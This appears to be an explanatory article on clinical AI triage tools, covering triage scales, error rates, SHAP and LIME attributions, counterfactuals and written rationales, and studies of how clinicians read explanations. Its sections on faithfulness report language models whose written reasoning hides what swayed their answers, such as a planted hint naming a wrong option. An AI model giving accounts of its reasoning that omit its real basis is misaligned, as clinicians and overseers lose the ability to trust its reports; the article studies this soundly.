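# How care teams use and interpret the explanations given by clinical AI tools

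## Triage, clinical AI tools and the people who read them

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. It is done by call handlers over the telephone and by nurses when patients arrive at an emergency department. Some now use a clinical AI tool, meaning software that uses a learned model to estimate a patient's risk, assign an urgency level or make some other recommendation. The tool often shows an explanation beside the recommendation, such as a list of risk factors or a few sentences of reasoning.

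A 38-year-old woman with asthma, for example, has been wheezing since the morning and calls an advice line in the evening. A call handler reads questions to her from a screen and types in her answers, and the software recommends what kind of service she needs and how soon. The handler is unsure about one answer and passes the call to a nurse, who can see the same record and question her again. The nurse advises a clinic visit the next day. At two in the morning she is worse, and a neighbour drives her to hospital. There a triage nurse measures a pulse of 112, a breathing rate of 26 and an oxygen level of 93%, and a different tool suggests an urgency level with a reason underneath. A charge nurse, who runs the floor, uses the level to decide who gets the next bed. The emergency physician who examines her starts from the same level, whether or not the tool's reason is still displayed.

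She is fictional, and her night combines two health systems. The telephone part is based on NHS 111, England's line for urgent but not life-threatening problems, and the hospital part uses the triage scale found in most American emergency departments.

### Care pathways and urgency scales

Telephone triage is mostly a decision about where the patient should receive care. A care pathway is the route the patient takes after the call, which may be self-care at home, a clinic visit, an ambulance or the emergency department. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Triage in Primary Care* that this kind of triage does not establish a diagnosis. If a patient is wheezing, the people on the call need to decide how long it can safely wait and who should look at it, but they don't need to work out the cause.

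Inside the hospital, triage is mostly about the order in which patients are seen, and nurses usually decide this using a five-level scale. On the American scale, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which the nurse works through in sequence.

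At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. Someone in severe respiratory distress who needs a breathing tube is level 1. At point B, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. A patient who is still getting enough oxygen but is struggling, speaks in two- or three-word sentences and could deteriorate fast is level 2. If both answers are no, the nurse moves to point C and estimates how many types of resource the visit will take. A nebulised drug and an X-ray each count as one type, while tablets and repeat prescriptions don't count. Two or more types make level 3, one makes level 4, and none makes level 5. An asthma patient who needs a nebuliser and a chest X-ray is therefore level 3. The handbook's example of level 5 is a 42-year-old with no symptoms who has lost an inhaler.

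At point D, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen level below 92% should make the nurse consider moving a level 3 patient up to level 2. The woman in the example meets two of these three criteria.

Levels 1 and 2 of this scale are judgements about danger, while levels 3 to 5 are largely forecasts of how much work the department will have to do. Level 4 therefore does not mean "mildly ill", and a good reason for assigning it would be a different sort of statement from a good reason for assigning level 2.

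### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. The two errors do unequal harm. The woman with asthma may stop breathing properly in the waiting room if the nurse under-triages her. If the nurse over-triages someone with a cold, that person gets a bed too soon and everyone else waits longer. That harm is real, but it is spread thinly, at least until the department is full.

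Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) made the largest count of triage errors, in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. Using records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020, they compared the triage level each nurse chose with what then happened to the patient. By their definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. After adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients. These figures are for version 4 of the scale; the current version 5 dates from 2023.

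Tests of triage methods commonly measure sensitivity, the share of critically ill patients rated urgent, and positive predictive value, the share of patients rated urgent who turn out to be critically ill. Sax and colleagues found a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity (the share of patients who were not critically ill and correctly got a lower rating) of 83.4%. Nurses put about 18% of all visits in levels 1 and 2. For 1,000 patients, those figures work out roughly as follows.

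| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated level 1 or 2 | 20 | 161 | 181 |
| Rated level 3, 4 or 5 | 10 | 809 | 819 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 20 out of 30, or about two thirds. Positive predictive value is 20 out of 181, or about 11%, so roughly nine in ten urgent ratings are not followed by a crisis. (The article gives the predictive value as 3.3, which does not fit its own counts and looks more like a mislabeled likelihood ratio.) The 161 patients who had no crisis were not all over-triaged, because level 2 is for people who might deteriorate, and most of them don't. Sax and colleagues counted over-triage separately, mainly by how few resources a patient ended up using.

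Measured sensitivity also depends on how a study defines critical illness. Sax and colleagues included anyone who needed certain drugs, and many level 3 ratings counted as too low because the patient needed an injection of concentrated sugar for low blood glucose. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies that used death or admission to intensive care instead, and found a sensitivity of about 82% on either measure. Individual studies ranged from 46% to 100% for death. At the pooled sensitivity, nearly one in five critically ill patients still gets a low rating. Wandl and colleagues conclude that doctors and nurses who see patients after triage have to stay cautious about everyone, including those with low ratings.

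Lowering the threshold for an urgent rating catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. A better model can reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it. In a review of 27 studies of digital triage, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled the effect of AI assistance and projected that it might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. These projections rest on assumed thresholds, and nobody has observed the effects in a hospital. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but staff have to work through each extra false alarm, and a nurse who has seen many of them will interpret the next alarm differently.

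### Rules, risk scores and language models

The oldest of the tools in use is the rule-based protocol. NHS 111 call handlers use one called NHS Pathways, a large set of linked questions based on clinicians' knowledge. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the questions continue until the answers can no longer safely exclude some condition. The software then gives a type of service and a time frame. NHS Pathways is not strictly a clinical AI tool, since it does not learn from data, but it belongs here because call handlers have worked this way for years and will compare any newer tool with it.

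In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe a risk score learned from records and in live use at three American emergency departments. Several of them work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. The model uses age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems to estimate the chances of critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and ordinary admission. If the chance of either of the first two outcomes is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. It sorts the remaining patients into levels 3 to 5 by their chance of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the suggested level and a short reason in plain language, which the software builds by calculating how much each input changed the estimate.

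Language models are the newest of these tools. They take in free text, such as a nurse's notes or a transcript of the conversation, and write a recommendation with their reasoning. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the reference ESI level in 72% of 50 cases. On a measure that penalises large misses more than small ones, it scored 0.90, while two experienced emergency nurses scored 0.83 and 0.84. The dialogues were artificial and the sample was small. It is also difficult to establish the correct answer for such tests. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested a language model that looks up guidelines and past cases before it answers, using the consensus of expert nurses as the main standard. The paper acknowledges that nurse ratings are an imperfect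 measure of how ill a patient was, so it also used standards based on what later happened to the patients.

Real products mix these designs. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a system on trial in nine Shanghai emergency departments in 2025. The system pulls vital signs from the hospital's records, uses language processing on the patient's complaint, and recommends a triage level to the nurse.

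For the woman with asthma, the three kinds of screen might look like this. The wording is made up.

| Tool | Who reads it | What is on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based protocol | Call handler | "Too breathless to finish a sentence?" *No.* After the last question: "Clinic visit within 24 hours." |
| Risk score learned from records | Triage nurse | "Suggested level: 2. Main factors: breathing rate 26, heart rate 112, asthma on problem list." |
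| Language model | Triage nurse or physician | "Suggested level: 2. She has used her reliever inhaler eight times today with little relief and is speaking in short phrases. She could worsen quickly and should not wait." |

The call handler gets no separate explanation. The sequence of answers is the reason for the result, and a colleague can retrace it question by question. The risk score comes with a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the predicted risk. The language model's paragraph is a written rationale and the only one of the three that mentions the inhaler. An experienced nurse would probably focus first on the eight puffs without relief, but the risk score that Levin and colleagues describe has no input for this unless it is entered in the complaint field.

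### Who may decide what

Call handlers at NHS 111 have no clinical training. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* notes that handlers can send an ambulance or book some appointments themselves. But they work within the protocol, and they look for a clinician when a case is complicated.

Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, explain that clinical advisors, mostly nurses and paramedics, may depart from the protocol when their own knowledge suggests a different course. They appear to use this freedom. In 972,221 calls about children between 2014 and 2017, the final advice was care at home in 31% of the calls that reached an advisor and 0.9% of those that a call handler dealt with alone. The two groups of calls already differed, so who handled the call does not fully explain the gap.

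In the emergency department, the triage nurse assigns the triage level, with or without a tool. Under the Emergency Nurses Association's rules, the nurse may later change the level only to a more urgent one, only if the patient gets worse while waiting, and must note the reason. The level doesn't change once a physician has seen the patient. A physician who thinks it was wrong simply orders the tests, starts the treatment, and decides whether to admit or discharge the patient. The original level therefore stays in the record, which helps anyone who reviews the case later.

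Supervisors mostly handle the consequences of triage decisions. The charge nurse should hear about a level 2 patient immediately and find the patient a place. The charge nurse should not pressure the triage nurse to choose a less urgent level because the department is full, which the association calls dangerous but not uncommon. On a telephone triage line, the supervisor may join a difficult call or review the recording later.

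### Automation bias, overrides and what explanations are for

Suppose the risk score had come back as level 3. The nurse has just heard about the inhaler, which the model has not taken into account, but enters level 3 anyway. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when one's own information should have led to a different decision. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias includes two kinds of error. The nurse commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the software raised no alert, as when a call handler doesn't tell a clinician about a worrying remark because no on-screen question covered it.

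Both kinds appeared in an experiment on prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Missing alerts and false reassurance are a particular concern in triage, where a false "normal" means under-triage. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites evidence that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

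The nurse could instead have entered level 2. That would be an override, a recorded decision not to follow the tool's recommendation. A nurse who thinks the tool's reasoning is nonsense but would have picked the same level doesn't record an override. People also override tools that are right, so a hospital can't tell from the override rate alone whether its nurses showed good judgement.

Designers hope that the explanations on these screens will make people readier to accept good advice and help them spot bad advice. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a review of the field, reports that clinicians' acceptance of AI recommendations is closely associated with their understanding of the rationale, and it treats opaque models as a barrier to adoption. Explanations can also give staff specific grounds for disagreement. A nurse who sees that a level 3 rests on a normal oxygen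 reading, with no mention of the inhaler, can object to that omission. Alamoudi and colleagues want explanations to help users match their trust to the tool's reliability, not to persuade them, and warn that badly designed explanations can increase over-reliance. For general practice, they suggest a short list of the main factors behind the recommendation, some indication of uncertainty, and a prompt to consider an override in high-risk borderline cases.

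## How the explanations are produced and what they can show

A risk model produces only a number from a patient's details. The list of main factors on the nurse's screen comes from a second calculation on the finished model. Other tools show similar past patients, a what-if statement, a paragraph of prose or a link to a guideline. Any of these may appear under the heading "Why this level?", but they come from different calculations and go wrong in different ways.

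### Dividing a risk among its inputs

*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical feature attribution for triage. Its models use 23 inputs, including six vital signs, age, the type of complaint and nine flags for existing illnesses, to predict whether a patient will need admission. A method called SHAP then calculates how far each input moved the patient's predicted probability from the model's average. The reader sees a row of bars showing which inputs raised the predicted risk and which lowered it.

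Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, but the idea behind it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's score among players who could have joined in any combination, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) recounts. In a risk model the inputs are the players and the predicted risk is the score. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, give the formula for the share of input *i* among *m* inputs:

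$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *M* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in brackets is the change in the average prediction when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

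Suppose a model predicts risk for the woman with asthma from the earlier example using two inputs, her breathing rate and her oxygen level. In this invented case, it predicts a risk of 8% with neither input, 20% with her breathing rate alone, 18% with her oxygen level alone, and 40% with both.

| Order of arrival | Breathing rate adds | Oxygen level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate first | 20 − 8 = 12 points | 40 − 20 = 20 points |
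| Oxygen level first | 40 − 18 = 22 points | 18 − 8 = 10 points |
| Average (the share) | 17 points | 15 points |

The shares sum to 32 points, the whole rise from 8% to 40%. On its own, breathing rate adds 12 points and oxygen adds 10. The other 10 points come from the combination, and the formula splits them equally between the two inputs. A nurse who sees "breathing rate +17, oxygen +15" can't tell that the two together add more than the sum of their separate effects, although that is probably the most clinically interesting thing about this prediction.

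Two inputs can be added in only two orders, but with 23 inputs, each one could be added to any of about 4.2 million combinations of the others, so the software has to take shortcuts. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, also warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. In triage, these are the patients who fall between two levels, for whom a nurse would most want an explanation.

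The most influential input to Brown and colleagues' model was the Emergency Severity Index level that the triage nurse had just assigned. If such a tool predicts that a patient is likely to need admission, mainly because of a level 2 rating, the explanation repeats the nurse's own judgement. She could easily mistake it for independent support.

### What a share does not mean

A share describes the model, and it can be accurate even when the model has learned something misleading. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a risk model, examined by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively, and the model didn't account for that treatment. An attribution for the woman in the example would have listed asthma as a factor lowering her risk. *Artificial Intelligence Models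 for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, points out that the dose of a drug given to raise blood pressure may reflect how ill the patient already was. A large share for the drug therefore doesn't mean that the drug is doing harm.

A share also doesn't show how much treatment would change the risk. Correcting her oxygen level would not necessarily take 15 points off, because "oxygen +15" is an average over different states of knowledge, and the formula doesn't use the model's output for a normal reading. If a nurse gives her oxygen and the reading rises to 98%, the invented model might return 19%, a fall of 21 points. Another model with the same shares could return 35%.

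*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and related methods can in the worst case do no better than random guessing at telling whether raising an input will raise or lower the prediction. Even an input with a share of zero may still affect the prediction. The shares are a reliable guide for a simple linear model, but a hospital usually cannot tell how close its own tool comes to the worst case. Whatever the model predicts after treatment, the oxygen mask has improved the patient's oxygen reading without opening her airways.

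### Why two methods can rank the same inputs differently

LIME, the other common attribution method, makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most similar to the original record most heavily, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, and traced their differences to three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each input's influence. Suppose the model's risk estimate rises steeply as oxygen falls past 93% but hardly changes between breathing rates of 22 and 30. LIME and SHAP could then rank the woman's readings differently and both be correct, because they measure slightly different things. LIME would probably put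 her oxygen level first, because small changes around her current reading move the estimate a lot. SHAP could still put her breathing rate first, because 26 breaths a minute is far from the average patient's rate.

Agreement between explanation methods varies widely across studies. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, they had the same top three inputs. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared three methods and found no correlation above 0.11 between their rankings. None of these studies tested a triage model. The closest to triage is probably *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous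 Structured ICU Data*, which compared SHAP with the weights that the model's own network placed on each input. The two agreed on heart rate and oxygen level but partly disagreed on breathing rate and temperature, which triage nurses also measure.

A single method can also give different explanations. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* shows that the top-ranked input can change depending on whether SHAP explains a probability, the logarithm of the odds or a yes-or-no decision. A triage tool usually converts a probability into a level, so its developer has to choose which output to explain. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) held a model fixed and sorted one continuous input into bands, such as "breathing rate 21 to 25", as a developer might. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed substantially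 while the class stayed the same. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, which is a reason to trust the order of a SHAP list more than the values printed beside it. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the same explanation.

Developers know that explanation methods can disagree, but they have no agreed way to resolve it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations for the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, participants either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. By the time a nurse sees the screen, somebody has usually picked one list of factors, and the screen doesn't show that another method would have ordered them differently.

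### Similar past cases and counterfactuals

Some tools show earlier patients instead of factors. The software compares the current patient's details with stored records and displays the nearest matches with their outcomes, for example "Of the 50 most similar patients, 11 went to intensive care." This is easy to read, but the result depends on how someone has defined "similar". If the records have no field for inhaler use, the woman's nearest matches will be people of her age with asthma and a fast pulse, some of whom may have been far less ill. The matched patients' outcomes also depend on the care they received, which is the same problem that caused the asthma model's error.

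Whether the similar patients influenced the recommendation depends on how the tool works. In what Krishna and colleagues call prototype-based models, the model makes its prediction by comparing the patient with stored examples. If the search is a separate feature added to a risk model, the 50 patients are background information and played no part in the estimate.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "With normal oxygen the suggested level would be 3." The software produces it by altering an input and running the model again. This directly shows how the result would change if the input were different, which people wrongly try to infer from a Shapley share. Bilodeau and colleagues found that such simple repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods if the user has a definite question.

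There are usually several possible counterfactuals. A slower breathing rate might also have brought the woman down to level 3, and so might a younger age, though the latter is of no practical use. Whichever one the tool displays will look like *the* reason. Some counterfactuals also describe medically unlikely patients, and the model may have been trained on few records like them. A hurried reader could also take "with normal oxygen, level 3" as permission to downgrade her once she is wearing an oxygen mask, when the statement only describes what the model would output if the oxygen reading were different.

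### Written rationales and cited sources

A language model writes a rationale from the notes or transcript and the developer's instructions. It generates the text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, and the nurse sees a paragraph that reads like a colleague's note. Other designs split the work between models. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a conventional model estimates the risk of death in intensive care and a language model writes the explanation. The language model then has only the information about the calculation that the developers pass on to it.

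A plausible explanation convinces the reader, while a faithful one reflects what caused the model's output. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. Language models are trained on many examples of people justifying medical decisions, so they can write a respectable justification for almost any recommendation, and sometimes they justify a different care pathway from the one they recommend. The way they generate an explanation doesn't ensure that it matches what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by steering models' answers with features of the prompt that the explanations never mentioned.

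For the woman with asthma, a model might choose level 2 because of the word "asthma" and then write a persuasive explanation about her inhaler. Every statement in the explanation could be true. If she has used the inhaler eight times with little relief, that is a good reason for level 2 regardless of how the model chose it, and the nurse can act on it. But the nurse can't conclude that the tool takes inhaler use into account, or that it will do so for the next patient.

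Some tools attach sources that the reader can check. The software searches a collection of guidelines or past cases for passages that resemble the patient's description, passes them to the language model, and prints links beside the text. Suppose the rationale says that an oxygen level of 93% meets the triage handbook's criterion for considering level 2. The handbook does contain this criterion, but the threshold is below 92%, so the claim is false. A nurse who knows the handbook would notice the error, while a new nurse would have to open the link. Even an accurate citation doesn't show that the passage influenced the answer, because the model might have recommended the same level without it.

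### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

Researchers can't judge a rationale's faithfulness from its text alone, so they remove or alter a fact it cites, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. If the tool still suggests level 2 when the notes no longer mention the inhaler, the inhaler may not have affected the original suggestion.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models gave up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blanked out one step's evidence at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, and overall accuracy fell slightly, by one to five percentage points. The researchers report that removals improved answers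 more often than they harmed them, but this compares the rate at which the few wrong answers were corrected with the rate at which the many right answers became wrong.

Another experiment in the same study is more convincing because the researchers knew what had swayed the models' answers. They added a line to the prompt that named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned this hint about half the time, and those of the other two models almost never did. In triage, a remark such as "probably anxiety" in the notes of an earlier call might sway a model's answer in the same way, although the study did not test that.

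The removal test is harder to interpret, because cases often contain several clues that support the same conclusion. Suppose the tool in the worked example suggests level 2 for any risk above 15%. The risk is still 18% without the breathing rate and 20% without the oxygen level, so removing either one leaves the suggested level unchanged. Both inputs would therefore appear irrelevant in the test, although together they account for the entire rise in risk.

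### Six models and 150 exam questions

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a broader version of the test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using 150 questions from the same exam collection and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. Each model had to write out its reasoning, list its key clinical concepts, choose an answer and state its confidence.

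| Measure | What the researchers did | Result across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the explanation | Asked each question ten times and compared the reasoning texts | Average similarity of 0.66 to 0.89, where 1 means identical |
| Causal faithfulness | Removed each cited concept from the question in turn and asked again | 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed (13% to 33% by model) |
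| Stability under rewording | Asked three paraphrases of each question | Same answer 49% to 90% of the time |

In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts for a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate. Removing the heart defect changes the model's answer, but removing the facial features does not. Three of the five concepts pass this test, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.60. Two of those three are DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The printed case doesn't name either diagnosis, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers removed them.

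Bolla and colleagues found that right answers had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. When a model answered correctly, 21.2% of its cited concepts made a difference, compared with 39.8% when it answered incorrectly. Explanations also scored lower on questions where a model gave the same answer every time. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Symptoms scored lowest of any type of concept, at 19.2%, which is a concern for triage because it relies heavily on symptoms. The researchers conclude that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are poor signs that an explanation is faithful.

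The overall figure of 23.3% is a useful warning, but the comparison between right and wrong answers is less reliable. When an identical question was repeated, the models' answers agreed only 73% to 96% of the time. The paper reports no control for this, so some of the answers that changed after a removal would probably have changed anyway. Chance changes are most common on questions where a model is close to switching between answers, and models also tend to get those questions wrong. This could explain much of the gap between right and wrong answers, and also the link with consistency. Another possible cause of the gap is that easy questions contain more redundant clues, a problem the paper acknowledges for its method in general. The 8.8% overlap may be an underestimate. Even one model's repeated answers to the same question shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, though the reasoning texts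 stayed similar, which suggests that the measure counts different wordings as different concepts.

Exam questions leave out most of what makes triage difficult. They supply all the facts and have one agreed answer among five options. In triage, facts may be missing or wrong, the patient may be getting worse, and staff must choose between levels or places of care. No nurse or doctor used the explanations in this study to make a decision, so it can't show whether an unfaithful rationale leads to worse decisions. High exam scores can't show this either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial on written cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

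### When the explanation is the rule

None of this testing is necessary for a purely rule-based tool such as NHS Pathways, because the handler's answers are the reason for the result. Anyone with access to the protocol can also see where a different answer would have led. Padmanabhan and colleagues classify decision trees and rule-based models separately, as transparent by design, and compare them to clinical scoring systems.

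Some newer tools are only partly transparent. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a system that includes written rules. One rule raises the estimated risk of readmission for a patient who came off a breathing tube less than 24 hours before leaving intensive care and still takes more than 24 breaths a minute. A nurse could check that against the chart in seconds. But the system also learns from streams of vital signs, and it uses attributions to explain that part. The tool in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) displays the equation that combines an estimate from vital signs with an estimate from clinical notes. The equation is exact, but both estimates come from learned models and need attributions to explain them.

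Simpler models can be less accurate. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, logistic regression, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read, ranked a random admitted patient above a random discharged one about 80% of the time. Their best model, which needed SHAP to explain it, did so 87% of the time. Whether the extra accuracy justifies relying on an explanation that only approximates the model probably depends on how staff use the explanation.

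An explanation can accurately show how a tool reached its recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong. If the handler types in the wrong answer about the woman's breathing, or if no question covers her inhaler, NHS Pathways will still show exactly how it came to recommend a clinic visit.

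## How clinicians read an explanation

To use an AI tool's explanation, a clinician has to notice it among everything else in the patient's record, compare it with their own assessment, judge whether it makes medical sense and decide what to do next. Researchers have studied these steps mostly in intensive care, through interviews and "think-aloud" sessions in which clinicians voice their thoughts as they work. The main studies all used past or simulated cases, so no patients were waiting for treatment while the clinicians read.

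### Whether they look at it

An early warning score estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate. *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* (2024) put such a score into a simulated patient record beside physicians' notes and clinical data. Twelve clinicians talked through cases resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They did not mention the score until the interviewers asked about it. They discussed it in later cases, but they were unsure how to interpret or apply it and acted on the clinical data instead. They thought it would be most useful in a list of many patients, to help them decide whom to see first.

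Some of the clinicians may have noticed the score and thought it added nothing. Either way, the interviewers' question changed how they discussed the later cases. This is a problem for most research on explanations, because an interviewer who shows a clinician an explanation and asks for an opinion ensures that the clinician reads it. Researchers learn what clinicians think of an explanation once they have read it, but not how often they would read one during a shift.

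Think-aloud sessions come a little closer to ordinary use. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments for four real past patients with sepsis. For each patient they decided whether to change the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The information on the screen grew from one patient to the next:

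1. The patient's data, with no AI.
2. A written recommendation from a model trained on the records of 18,143 patients.
3. The recommendation and a feature attribution showing five main factors.
4. The recommendation and a chart of five alternative treatments, which showed the model's estimate of each one's value and how often clinicians had chosen it in the past.

The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with the treatment clinicians had most often given. Seven of the 24 participants never let the recommendation affect a decision. These seven made 21 decisions with the tool, and in three of those they did not mention the recommendation, although it was clearly displayed.

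### Comparing it with their own assessment

Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the recommendation.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment in every decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted parts of the recommendation, such as one treatment but not the other, or changed the dose or timing |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the recommendation or decided for themselves |
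| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some part of it every time |

Even the negotiators were not swayed by the tool in half of the 36 decisions they made with it. In 14 of the 36, they agreed with the model about fluids or vasopressors, but not both. One clinician accepted a recommendation to start vasopressors, then rechecked the record, noticed that the patient had received no fluids, and decided to give those too. Counting only accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this partial use.

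A recommendation could also make clinicians doubt a decision without changing it, and the treatment record would not show that doubt. One clinician who ignored the tool said it made them think harder about vasopressors, when normally they would have given fluids without a second thought.

Clinicians in interviews also describe comparing a tool's output with their own thinking. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning system. Twelve of the 14 said they would trust such a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. Seven wanted explanations that matched how they already understood the patient, and one senior doctor preferred a list of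 factors because it fitted "my ground truth".

Clinicians can use an explanation quickly when it connects the alert to signs they already consider important. According to Rahman and colleagues, senior clinicians may use the tool mainly for confirmation and turn to the explanation when the output surprises them. The clinicians often saw no need for an explanation for routine matters such as allocating beds or ordering standard blood tests. They were more interested in one when the patient's condition or the decision was complicated.

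### Judging whether it is plausible

An unexpected explanation can prompt a clinician to reconsider, or it can make them distrust the tool. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) saw both reactions to AICare, which estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over time, along with a ranked list of factors and a summary written by a language model. Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics each assessed ten past cases, five of them with the tool.

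One kidney doctor, who usually looked at albumin and potassium, noticed that the tool gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this had "opened up my thinking" and would lead her to check the research literature. A more senior colleague at another hospital distrusted the tool because she thought its high ranking of cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, contradicted established knowledge. A third doctor noticed that digestive disease was listed as a risk in the tool's summary, although the patient's record showed none. She said a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense.

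The third doctor caught a definite error, since anyone could compare the summary with the record. The cystatin C ranking is harder to judge, because the model may have been wrong or may have found a pattern the doctor didn't expect. A plausibility check can't show which. It would probably catch the risk model that treated asthma as protective, because any nurse would find that odd, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong recommendation with an ordinary-sounding reason.

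Sometimes an explanation looks implausible because it doesn't cover what the reader wants to know. One clinician in the sepsis study wanted to know why a low level of urea in the blood was a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation when the chart didn't make this clear. The question was fair, but the attribution in the chart explained only how the model had placed the patient in one of 750 groups. The model had chosen the treatment for each group in a separate step. Another clinician described spending extra mental energy on guessing where the recommendations came from.

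### Working out what to do

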